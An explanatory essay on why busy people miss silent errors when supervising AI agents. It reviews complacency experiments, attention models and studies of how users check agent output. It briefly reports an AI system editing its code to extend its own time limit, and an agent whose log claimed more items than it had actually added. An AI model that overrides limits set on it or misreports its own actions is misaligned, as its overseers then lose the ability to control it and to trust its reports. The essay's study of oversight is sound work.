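# Supervising an AI Agent While Busy With the Task It Serves

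## The user, the agent and the task they share

A personal AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools, accounts or files to carry out multi-step work for one person. The person states a goal, and the agent works out the steps and takes them. People usually hand work over to get on with something else, so the agent's supervisor tends to have other work to do. Oversight here means noticing what the agent does wrong, judging it correctly and being able to stop or correct it. Decades ago, researchers found much the same problem in pilots and plant operators, whose machines did most of the work but who had to step in when something failed.

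An analyst, for example, has to write a quarterly sales report on her company's five regional offices. She writes the text while her agent gathers the figures from shared folders, fills in a spreadsheet and asks colleagues for whatever is missing. Writing is her primary task, the work that holds her attention while the agent runs. The agent is in background operation, which means it works out of her view while she does something else.

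Partway through, the agent makes one mistake. The northern office sold goods worth 1.2 million, and customers returned 0.2 million of them, so its net sales were 1.0 million. The company reports net sales, but the agent enters 1.2 million. Net sales a year earlier were 1.1 million, so the spreadsheet now shows growth of 9 per cent when sales actually fell by 9 per cent. This is a silent error, a mistake that produces no warning or other outward sign, and the analyst's chance of catching it depends on much more than how careful she is.

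### Agents on sale in late 2026

The analyst's set-up is now an ordinary consumer product. In July 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, an agent for multi-step jobs across a person's apps and files. MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026) likened it to Anthropic's Claude Cowork, since both can use the customer's computer in the background. OpenAI's suggested uses include checking dashboards every morning and updating a presentation when feedback arrives by email, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

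On 29 September OpenAI went further with "dots", which the *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe as always-on agents that keep making progress between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. Each dot has its own cloud computer, so it keeps working when the user closes the laptop. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and take messages through Slack or Microsoft Teams. Dots were first available with the more expensive subscriptions, and on 2 December OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus at no extra cost. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported a new activity view in which users can monitor, stop or redirect background work.

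Before a dot buys anything through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature, the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. This is an approval prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Many other actions go ahead without a prompt. The default setting for plugins, the connections between ChatGPT and other apps, is "Allow low-risk actions", and software may also review an agent's actions in the user's place. When OpenAI applied that default to new health data connections in September, it said that more than 70 per cent of the feature's users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use the data without asking each time. That figure shows what people prefer, but it is not evidence that they would notice if an unprompted action went wrong.

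### Waiting, working alongside, and being represented

How much attention the user gives the agent depends on how they divide the task, and that division varies across studies of oversight.

The analyst could start the agent, watch the screen until the spreadsheet is full, and then begin writing. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) studied 31 people in roughly this position. Participants thought aloud while they gave simple tasks to two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. They generally got the tasks done and were impressed, but they misjudged what the agents could do and struggled with the volume of messages. They had only the agent to attend to, so a user who also had a report to finish would probably have had more trouble with the messages.

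In the running case, the user and the agent work on different parts of the same job. This helps in one way, because she is thinking about regional sales and might find a recovery in the north surprising. But she is looking at the sentences she is writing. The most relevant studies are of people who monitor a machine while doing a second task.

The agent may also deal live with other people on the analyst's behalf, for instance by agreeing a deadline with the northern manager over chat. It already does a little of this whenever it writes to a colleague. A mistake in a live exchange reaches the other person immediately, and correcting the spreadsheet afterwards does not unsend the message. Ortiz reported that OpenAI is working on dots that join meetings, take notes and start follow-ups.

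Studies in which people only watch for errors are better evidence of what busy users will miss than of what they will catch. Someone who misses an error while watching for it is unlikely to catch it while writing a report, but someone who catches it while watching might still miss it while writing.

### How one wrong step becomes many

An agent that operates ordinary software runs in a loop. As Shome and colleagues describe it, a model reads the screen, a language model generates the next command given the user's goal, and a controller carries it out by simulating human input. The loop then repeats from what the screen now shows, including the results of any earlier mistake.

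A whole job follows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, traces it from goal to plan to action. The model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps, software tools carry out the steps, and the user gets back an output and a record of what happened. The user has delegated decisions about how to do the work as well as the work itself. Passi and Singh describe a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what the user asked for and what the agent does. The analyst asked for "sales figures" without specifying net or gross, and the agent made the wrong assumption.

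The error then spreads to the growth rate and the company total, which both depend on the northern figure. The agent already has a request to send to the northern manager, so it adds a question about what drove the growth. The analyst glances at the sheet and starts a paragraph on the northern recovery. After perhaps ten minutes, one wrong cell has caused four problems, including a question that has already reached the manager.

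An agent is more likely to make a mistake on a longer job. If it takes n steps and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a run with no errors is pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 50, that is about 0.61, so roughly two runs in five contain a mistake. Real steps are not independent. Agents sometimes catch and repair their own errors, which makes the formula too pessimistic, and sometimes build on them, so the errors that survive come in clusters. In either case, the number of steps matters, and so does how early someone checks the work.

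### Before, during and after the run

Passi and Singh divide oversight into steering before the agent starts, monitoring while it works, and auditing after it finishes. Their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists give agents research tasks and check the results against the methods of their field.

Steering includes both limits and guidance. The analyst can restrict the agent to one folder and require approval before it sends any message. She can also tell it that "sales" means net of returns. This suits a busy person because she does it before her attention goes elsewhere, but it is hard to know what to say. The laboratory's members argued over how much method to write into their instructions. Sparse instructions left the agent to supply its own method, while very detailed ones settled so much in advance that the agent had little left to do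 except assemble the answer. The analyst has the same difficulty, and she didn't mention returns because it hadn't occurred to her that anyone could get them wrong.

Limits can fail too. When the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a 2024 system for automating research, some experiments ran past their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiments faster.

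Monitoring means reading the agent's activity as it happens, approving intermediate results and stopping the run if necessary. It is the only one of the three that can catch an error before it spreads, but it requires attention when the analyst has least to spare. A well-chosen cue can reduce the attention needed. The laboratory's lead researcher showed Passi and Singh a plot of a walking fruit fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate, so the two curves should rise and fall in opposite phase, and if they don't, an earlier step has gone wrong. Similarly, the analyst could compare the spreadsheet's total with the figure in the company accounts, which would expose the extra 0.2 million. Such cues catch only some errors. The same researcher described a slip that shifts every label by one video frame, because one programming language counts from zero and another from one, but leaves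 the curves looking fine.

An analyst can audit the agent's work after she finishes her draft, so auditing is the natural choice for someone who was busy. The laboratory's experience with it is not encouraging. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging the speeds for each fly and then across the group. Its answers fell within the permitted range, and the scientists at first counted the run a success. They found only by going through the steps that the agent had used a single fly, which happened to be close to average, to represent the whole group.

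Experts had to go back over the procedure to find this, and procedures can be long. Passi and Singh cite a test that asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to produce two city names. An audit also has to look beyond the answer. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues distinguish whether the agent achieved the goal from whether it changed anything else along the way. For example, an agent could produce a perfect spreadsheet for the analyst but erase last quarter's version.

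### What the supervisor needs

Whenever the analyst looks at the agent's work, she needs four things. She has to notice that the northern figure looks wrong. She has to judge the problem correctly, recognising that gross sales is the wrong measure rather than concluding that the north had a good quarter. She has to take over by stopping the agent, correcting the cell and everything that depends on it, and writing to the northern manager. She also needs the skill to do all this, which in practice means being able to compile the figures without the agent.

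Passi and Singh's list (knowledge, observation, control and intervention) covers similar ground from the designer's side. In the products they looked at, builders put most of their effort into intervention, such as pause buttons and confirmation requests, and less into helping users know and see what the agent is doing. A confirmation request is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work, but a pause button is of little use to people who can't tell when to press it.

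Much of this problem predates AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the human operator's job harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, including stepping in when things fail. They install the machine because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check its work. Meanwhile, the operator loses the practice and up-to-date knowledge of the process needed to step in. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her operators had the plant as their whole job, whereas the analyst must supervise the agent while writing a report.

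Later researchers gave names to the ways in which this goes wrong, and the names recur throughout the literature on agents.

**Situation awareness** is knowing what is going on well enough to act on it. Mica Endsley, an engineer who worked on aviation, divided it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. The analyst has the first level if she sees that the agent has filled the northern row and written to the manager. She has the second if she understands that the figure includes returned goods, so the growth is not real, and the third if she foresees that the agent will rank the five offices by growth and send the ranking round. A user can have the first level without the others, and a list of completed steps on a screen supplies little more than the first.

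The **out-of-the-loop problem** is that people who have been watching automation, or ignoring it, take over more slowly and perform worse than people who were doing the work. If the analyst had filled in the sheet herself, she would remember that the northern folder held two columns of sales. Instead, she opens a finished table and has to work out where each number came from before she can safely change any of them. Bainbridge observed that plant operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but the analyst has no time to prepare when a puzzled manager calls.

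**Automation complacency** is checking a usually reliable system less often than its failures warrant. Suppose the agent has compiled three quarterly reports without a fault, and the analyst, who used to compare every figure with its source, now checks only that the cells are filled. Checking a reliable agent less is sensible. It becomes complacency only when she checks less than the remaining errors justify, and she cannot easily know how much checking they justify. Passi and Singh argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones for this reason, and experiments on people who monitor automation alongside other tasks have found the effect.

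**Skill decay** is the loss, through lack of practice, of the ability to do or judge a task. After two years of delegating the spreadsheets, the analyst may no longer remember that the northern office records its returns in a separate column, so the 1.2 million would not look wrong to her even if she looked straight at it. Bainbridge gave a reason to expect this: people retrieve knowledge well when they use it often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand. The analyst compiled these reports herself for some years, but a colleague who joins the company now and has an agent from the first day may never learn what the northern figure should look like.

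## Why people miss an agent's errors while doing other work

The analyst can't question the northern figure until she looks at it, and looking interrupts her writing. She has to leave a half-finished sentence, find the spreadsheet, recall what the agent was supposed to be doing, and then find her place in the paragraph again. How useful these checks are depends on how often something is wrong. If her last twenty found nothing, another seems a poor use of her time. A demanding primary task and an agent with a good record both make her less likely to check.

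For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked its work more when the stakes were high and less when they were rushed or the AI had done well before. One gave a coding agent its instructions, did something else and came back only to inspect what it had built. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Interviews can't measure how many errors such people miss. Some of the best evidence on that comes from flight simulations in the early 1990s.

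### The complacency experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people worked at a simulated cockpit on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the set-up, with results from 24 adults. Each participant had three jobs on one screen. They did two by hand, using a joystick to keep a drifting target centred in a window and switching pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. Software did the third, which was to check four gauges for pointers that had shifted away from the middle.

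When the software caught a fault, it turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press the right key. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. In the constant-reliability group, the software caught 14 faults in every block for half the participants and 9 for the rest. In the variable-reliability group, it alternated between catching 14 and 9 from block to block. Participants in both groups therefore had an average of four and a half faults per block to catch themselves.

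Everyone first practised all three jobs by hand. The experimenters then told them to concentrate on the target and the fuel, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block, and the gap widened over the two hours. After the fourth block, the variable group was catching more than 80 per cent of the faults the software missed, while the constant group stayed at a low level. According to the 1993 article, the constant group became substantially worse at about 20 minutes. For the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the researchers switched the software off, so participants had to find every fault themselves. The constant group improved but still did not reach the variable group's level.

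Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected faults very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, whichever pattern of reliability they were given. People therefore missed faults because they were busy with something else, not because the faults were hard to see.

Within the constant group, participants whose software missed seven faults in every block did no better than those whose software missed two, which does not fit the simple idea that people look less at a more reliable system. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. They suggested that people form a fixed view of a system that always behaves the same way, but not of one that keeps changing. The 1992 figures cover only two levels of reliability, both far too low to be acceptable in a product, so they don't rule out an effect of reliability over a wider range.

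A smaller test in the same report is closer to the analyst's situation. Software did one of the three jobs while the participant did the other two, and it occasionally did its job slightly badly, for instance by letting the target drift. Participants afterwards reported noticing 50 per cent of these lapses in tracking, 40 per cent in gauge monitoring and 25 per cent in fuel management, the most complex of the three. Only six people supervised each job. They had to remember the lapses until the end of the block, so they may have noticed more than they reported.

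These failures were all frequent, but a good agent fails rarely. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested that case by giving people a single automation failure to find in a session. People who had other tasks were more likely to miss it than people who were only monitoring, and more likely to miss it late in the session than early. This result is a better guide to the analyst's chances of noticing the wrong entry in her spreadsheet, because it is the only one and no earlier failures have put her on guard.

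### Complacency as a matter of attention

In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treated complacency as a result of how people divide their attention rather than a fault of character. It appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

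In their account, a person looks less often, nothing bad seems to happen, and so the person keeps looking less. Noticing a failure interrupts this and brings some attention back. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that discovering an AI had cited an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it". An unnoticed error has no such effect. If the analyst never learns that the northern figure was wrong, she will count this quarter as another success and check even less in the next.

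Parasuraman and Manzey also stressed that attention takes more than looking. People can look straight at a reading that contradicts the automation and fail to take it in. The analyst might open the spreadsheet at the right moment with her mind still on her paragraph, see only that five rows are filled, and close it.

### When the agent speaks for its user

The simulated cockpit had no other people in it, but an agent often deals with the user's colleagues. *Conversational Agents on Your Behalf* (Cheng, Shirado and Kasahara, 2025) studied 18 pairs of people on five-minute voice calls. One person in each pair, the user, had to find out about a fictional student from the other while secretly doing two-digit sums as fast as possible. The agent answered with recorded clips of the user's voice, which a language model chose to suit the conversation.

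Each user made three calls. In one, they had no agent. In another, the agent handled the whole call, and the user could neither hear it nor step in. In the third, the user could listen, read a live transcript and speak at any time, and the agent handled whatever the user did not.

Users got the most sums right when the agent handled the call alone. They got 33 per cent fewer right with no agent and 36 per cent fewer when they shared the call with the agent, so the chance to oversee it eliminated the gain from delegating. Their conversation partners rated the conversations about equally well in all three cases, and 15 of the 18 partners never suspected that software was involved.

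Nine users described discomfort at being shut out of the fully automated call, and one compared it to being "in the dark". But thirteen said sharing the call took more effort, and eleven felt compelled to follow the dialogue closely. Nine kept monitoring even when the agent was responding appropriately, although they interrupted it only about once every two calls.

Some of the lost sums were due to talking rather than monitoring, because users in the shared call still spoke more than half as many words as they did with no agent. Even so, they spoke 42 per cent fewer words, with no measured gain. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether listening helped users catch the agent's mistakes, so the experiment shows the losses from oversight but not its benefits.

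People in the cockpit experiments watched too little, while people on the calls watched so much that they might as well have done without the agent. Time and the stakes probably explain the difference. The callers had never used such an agent before, and each call was over in five minutes, well before the 20-minute point when the constant group in the cockpit fell behind. The agent was also using the callers' own voices. Cheng and colleagues expect some of the monitoring to fade as people get used to these agents, but suspect that people will keep attending to anything that represents them personally. If that is also true of written messages, the analyst will watch how her agent phrases its questions to the northern manager and neglect the spreadsheet that contains the mistake.

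### How often the analyst would have to look

Suppose the analyst glances at the agent every T seconds. After the agent makes an error, it stays easy to undo for w seconds. If she looks within that time, she recognises it with probability r. An error is equally likely to occur at any point between two glances, so the wait until her next one can be anything from zero to T. The chance that she looks in time is w/T, or 1 if T is shorter than w. This gives

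chance of a timely catch = min(1, w/T) × r.

Suppose the agent writes to the northern manager 30 seconds after it enters the wrong figure, so w = 30. The analyst glances at the agent's work every two minutes and recognises the error two times in five when she sees it. Her chance of catching it before the message goes out is 30/120 × 0.4, or 10 per cent. Looking every minute would double that chance to 20 per cent, but it would also double the interruptions to her own work.

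| Seconds between glances | Chance of a timely catch | Time spent, at 10 seconds a glance | Time spent, with 20 more seconds to resume writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 5% | 4% | 13% |
| 120 | 10% | 8% | 25% |
| 60 | 20% | 17% | 50% |
| 30 | 40% | 33% | 100% |

The last column includes the time the analyst takes to resume writing after each glance, which would be missed by timing only how long she views the spreadsheet. If she needs another 20 seconds to resume her sentence, looking every 30 seconds leaves no time to write, and she still misses three out of five errors.

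These inputs are illustrative, and the formula rests on several assumptions. It treats her glances as evenly spaced, but real glances cluster, perhaps at the ends of paragraphs. If they come at random and average one every two minutes, the chance falls from 10 to about 9 per cent. The formula also assumes that the error is visible as soon as it happens and that its timing is unrelated to when she looks. Finally, it counts only one look per error. A second look inside the window would help if it gave her a fresh chance to recognise the problem, but someone who has just accepted 1.2 million as the northern sales figure will probably accept it again.

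The formula also shows that looking more often takes a lot of attention for the improvement it brings in the odds of catching an error. If the agent delayed its message until two minutes after filling in the cell, w would be 120, and the same glances every two minutes would give a 40 per cent chance without taking more attention. Displays that shorten each glance would also help, but only if people still recognise what is wrong. Doubling r from 0.4 to 0.8 would improve the odds as much as doubling the number of glances, but recognition rates for silent errors are often poor.

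### Several agents and one person

An analyst who finds one agent useful may well start two more, and three agents probably make more errors than one. If she still glances once every two minutes and checks the agents in turn, she sees each one only every six minutes, and her chance of catching any given error in time falls from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent.

Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably when its user ignores it, and interaction effort (IE), which is roughly the time the user needs to deal with it. One robot then takes up a share IE/(IE + NT) of the user's attention, and the rest is free for other things. The number of robots the user can run, which they called fan-out, is one divided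 by that share:

fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE.

An agent that works alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention takes a sixth of a person's time, so one person can supervise six such agents (a fan-out of six) if she does nothing else. If the analyst wants to keep three-quarters of her time for writing, the remaining quarter is enough for one and a half agents, so in practice she can run one.

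In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested a version of the formula with simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. Each person had 18 robots available and competed for prizes. With robots that stopped at any obstacle, people kept an average of about 1.5 working at once. With robots that planned a way round nearby obstacles, the average rose to 5.1, or 9.1 when the maze had fewer obstacles. On a smaller display that forced people to scroll, the average of 5.1 fell to 4.0.

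The formula's predictions tend to be too optimistic, partly because interaction effort is not fixed. Besides solving a robot's problem and giving the command, the user has to work out which robot needs help and remember what it was doing, and both take longer with more robots. When Olsen and Wood slowed one type of robot so that each could go longer without attention, people kept 4.4 of them active instead of 1.6, but the effort per robot rose by about 40 per cent. People also stepped in earlier than a robot's abilities required, because they saw trouble ahead or did not trust the robot. A doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), attributes the older models' over-optimistic predictions to this mixing of what the robot can do with how the human behaves.

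Silent errors cause a worse problem for the formula. Olsen and Wood's simplest robots stopped when they hit an obstacle, and a stopped robot is easy to spot. Olsen and Goodrich mentioned a harder case, in which a robot moves quickly toward its target but is heading into a dead end, so it looks effective while making negative progress. The analyst's agent is in the same position once it enters the wrong figure. Anyone who measured its neglect time by how long it kept producing plausible work would get a misleadingly high number.

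For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at one organisation, eight of whom usually ran three coding-agent sessions in parallel. Most had started doing this to fill the time they spent waiting for a single agent. For one who ran five or six, supervising the agents had become the primary task: "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Developers who turned away from an agent even briefly often missed an update. The signals they missed most reliably were errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response. If people miss an agent that has stopped and is waiting for them, they are unlikely to notice one that has made an error and kept working.

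Agents that share a supervisor also compete for that person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this as a queue in which the human can answer at most one question at a time, so each answer delays every other waiting task. Adding a task can even reverse the order in which the person should answer two others. An agent that asks whenever it is unsure may be behaving well when considered alone, but taking attention that another agent needs more.

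### When ignoring the agent is sensible

Attention is limited, so someone busy with other work may be right to ignore a reliable agent. Moray and Inagaki raised this objection to the complacency research in 2000, arguing that a missed failure does not prove complacency because even a person who divides attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere.

The analyst can use the glance model to estimate roughly how often checking the agent is worthwhile. Suppose the agent makes one error every two hours, and each is easy to undo for only the first 30 seconds. A glance at a random moment falls within such a window about once in 240 times. If the analyst recognises two errors in five, she catches one for every 600 glances. At ten seconds a glance, she spends 100 minutes looking for each error she catches in time, or five hours if she also needs 20 seconds to get back to her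 writing. If a missed error takes 20 minutes to fix later, she clearly saves time by ignoring the agent. If the agent improves to one error in 20 hours, each catch takes ten times as long, and she has even less reason to look.

So the objection holds when errors are rare, cheap to repair and likely to come to light in a later check. The analyst must also know roughly how rare they are, which is difficult when errors are silent. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of getting something wrong in each quarterly report has about a 51 per cent chance of producing three clean ones in a row. If she would recognise only two errors in five, the chance that all three look clean to her is about 78 per cent. Her good experience with the agent is therefore weak evidence that she can stop checking.

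Rational neglect also does not fully explain the cockpit results. Both groups received the same instructions and had, on average, the same number of faults to find that the automation had missed. The variable group caught far more of them and did no worse at tracking or fuel management, which suggests that the constant group could have looked more often with little harm to its other work. However, extra monitoring may have been tiring in a way that the scores did not measure. Participants also had less reason to care than a pilot would, because a fault that nobody fixed corrected itself after ten seconds.

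Ignoring an agent can be reasonable if the person has decided to do it, but busy people may also stop checking its work without noticing. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed knew that they were letting low-priority work through unchecked, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another admitted that, when very busy, they might not notice they had stopped thinking about what they were accepting. The analyst could reasonably ignore her agent while it reads folders and fills in a draft, provided that she checks the figures before anyone else sees them. She needs to decide this before she starts writing, because the agent may send its message to the northern manager while she is in the middle of a paragraph.

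## Why a check often fails to find the error

Suppose the analyst does check the figures before anyone else sees them. She adds up the five regions and gets the company total. She recalculates the north's growth and gets 9 per cent, as the agent did. Both calculations are correct, but neither could reveal the mistake because both use the same wrong figure. To find it, she would have to open the northern folder and check whether the 1.2 million includes returned goods.

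### What happened to 71 silent errors

After the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment on how well people check. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent to write six short functions. In every set of three, the agent wrote one function correctly, one with a silent error that still passed the automatic checks, and one with an error that failed the checks and triggered a comment pointing to the problem. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

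People fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 usable cases (39 per cent). The researchers reviewed what each person had typed and tested to see how far they got.

| How far the participant got | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) | Both rounds (71 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the compulsory one | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
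| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed the error | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Only six people failed because they relied on the compulsory check alone. The most common problem was choosing the wrong thing to check. In 23 cases, people did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five more, they tested for a plausible risk that was unrelated to the actual error. Another five people had evidence of the error but didn't see what it meant, and four recognised the error but failed to fix it. Of the 28 successes, two came from other methods, such as reading the code directly.

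One of the tasks shows why a generic check is so weak. The function had to keep a running total of each member's charges, adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges. The agent's code left out refunds too. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this error, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, although the requirements cover cancellations. A test in which a member pays 50 and gets 50 back would reveal it, because the total should be zero and the faulty code gives 50. A test can expose an error only if correct and faulty code would give different answers, so the person designing it needs some idea of what might be wrong.

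The analyst's agent has made nearly the same mistake. Participants did better on this task than on any other, fixing the error in 9 of 12 cases. But they had an advantage over her, because their written brief mentioned refunds and her instructions never mentioned returns. Their worst result was 1 in 12, on code that merged two classes if one ended exactly when the next began. Because the results varied so much between tasks, the overall 39 per cent depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted.

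Programming skill helped people fix the silent errors. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Knowledge of the work seems to matter more than experience with the tool, which is a reason to worry about people losing their skills as they delegate.

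Participants also improved from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Between rounds, they saw the results of their first three tasks, and one said this "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". They were no more likely to do an extra check in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better. The first-round figure is probably closer to what a user would manage without a warning.

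### Sure of the wrong answer

People missed or failed to fix a silent error in 43 cases, and in 34 of these (79 per cent) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident after failure as after success, and seeing their first-round results did not significantly change their confidence. On the task with the merged classes, where only one person in 12 succeeded, average confidence was 4.08.

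People had a somewhat better sense of how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen participants fixed one silent error and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher on the task where they succeeded. But finding an error is itself a good reason to feel thorough. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the error, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone on repairs.

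A larger experiment found the same mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which are statements of what should be true when a piece of code runs. The programmers judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

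How much should a clean check reassure the analyst? Suppose her agent has a 20 per cent chance of making an error in a report, and her check would expose an error with probability d. If the check never raises a false alarm, then

chance of an error after a clean check = 0.2(1 − d) / [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8].

If d is 0.39, the overall rate in the experiment, a check that finds nothing lowers the risk only from 20 to 13 per cent. If she just adds up the columns again, d is zero for an error like hers and the risk stays at 20 per cent. Participants who had produced revealing evidence recognised the error in 30 of 35 cases, and a check that good would lower the risk to about 3 per cent. The evidence about confidence suggests she might feel equally sure after any of these checks.

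### Alert, but not for long

A visible failure seemed to make people check the next piece of work more carefully. Participants fixed the silent error in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. This fits the older account of complacency, in which people pay more attention after a failure and less again once the work appears to be going well.

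But only six people contributed those 11 cases, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. The gap remained after adjusting for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. They also found no lasting benefit, since participants fixed about 39 per cent of the silent errors before a visible failure and 40 per cent of those after it. If alertness fades this fast, an analyst who sees a bad mistake in one quarterly report will be little more likely to catch an error in the next.

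### When the method looks reasonable

An agent that searches the web leaves a record of pages, clicks and summaries that is too long to fit on one screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft-led studies of how people check such records. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology firm, who used Magentic-UI, an interface for watching and steering a web agent.

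In the first study, participants ran three agent jobs at once: putting a pizza in an online basket, listing a cookery site's tuna appetisers, and calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three added items when the basket had gained only two, and the participant believed the log.

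The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished job: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written answer with clickable citations, and a specification listing what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants correctly judged 39 per cent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the citations and 65 per cent with the specification. They took longest with the specification, about nine minutes for each wrong answer. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is tentative.

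People often explained that they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed sensible. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The flowchart probably encouraged this, because it showed the order of the steps but little detail about each one. The analyst's agent opened the right folders, copied a sales figure for each region and calculated growth, so a flowchart of its work would look sensible too.

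For the third study, the researchers added a specification to the full record and linked each entry to highlighted text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this version and four with the ordinary record, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 77 per cent with the new version and 73 per cent with the ordinary one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either version, so the whole gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers.

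People who caught an error did so faster with the new version, taking 230 seconds on average compared with 271 for the ordinary record. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new version, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The confidence scores come from 11 judgements for each version, which would be thin evidence on their own.

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, found much the same with a different tool. In 96 runs by web agents, they found that only a quarter of the steps contained evidence needed to check the answer. Their tool picks out the pages that matter and highlights the relevant parts. When 14 people used it, the average time for a correct judgement fell from 168 to 130 seconds, and confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of seven. Accuracy on wrong answers was 68 per cent with the tool and 61 per cent without it, but the tool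 had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy. In both experiments, better-organised evidence made people faster and more confident without clearly making them better at finding errors.

### The shortcuts developers take

People who oversee agents as part of their job also limit how much they check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent work and did most of their checking afterwards, using several shortcuts.

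Some people checked the agent's plan instead of its work. They had often worked hard to agree on the plan, and then assumed that the agent had followed it. This check can miss an error if the agent departs from the plan or if the plan leaves the crucial choice open. The analyst could not tell from a plan to "collect regional sales" whether the agent meant gross or net sales.

Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. That might work if the tests covered everything the user wanted, but every silent error in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues passed the automatic checks. Some participants had the agent write more tests without asking what those tests left out.

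Developers also skimmed the results for anything that looked odd. Skimming quickly finds a missing file or a pointless function, but it doesn't catch an error that looks ordinary, such as an incorrect sales figure of 1.2 million.

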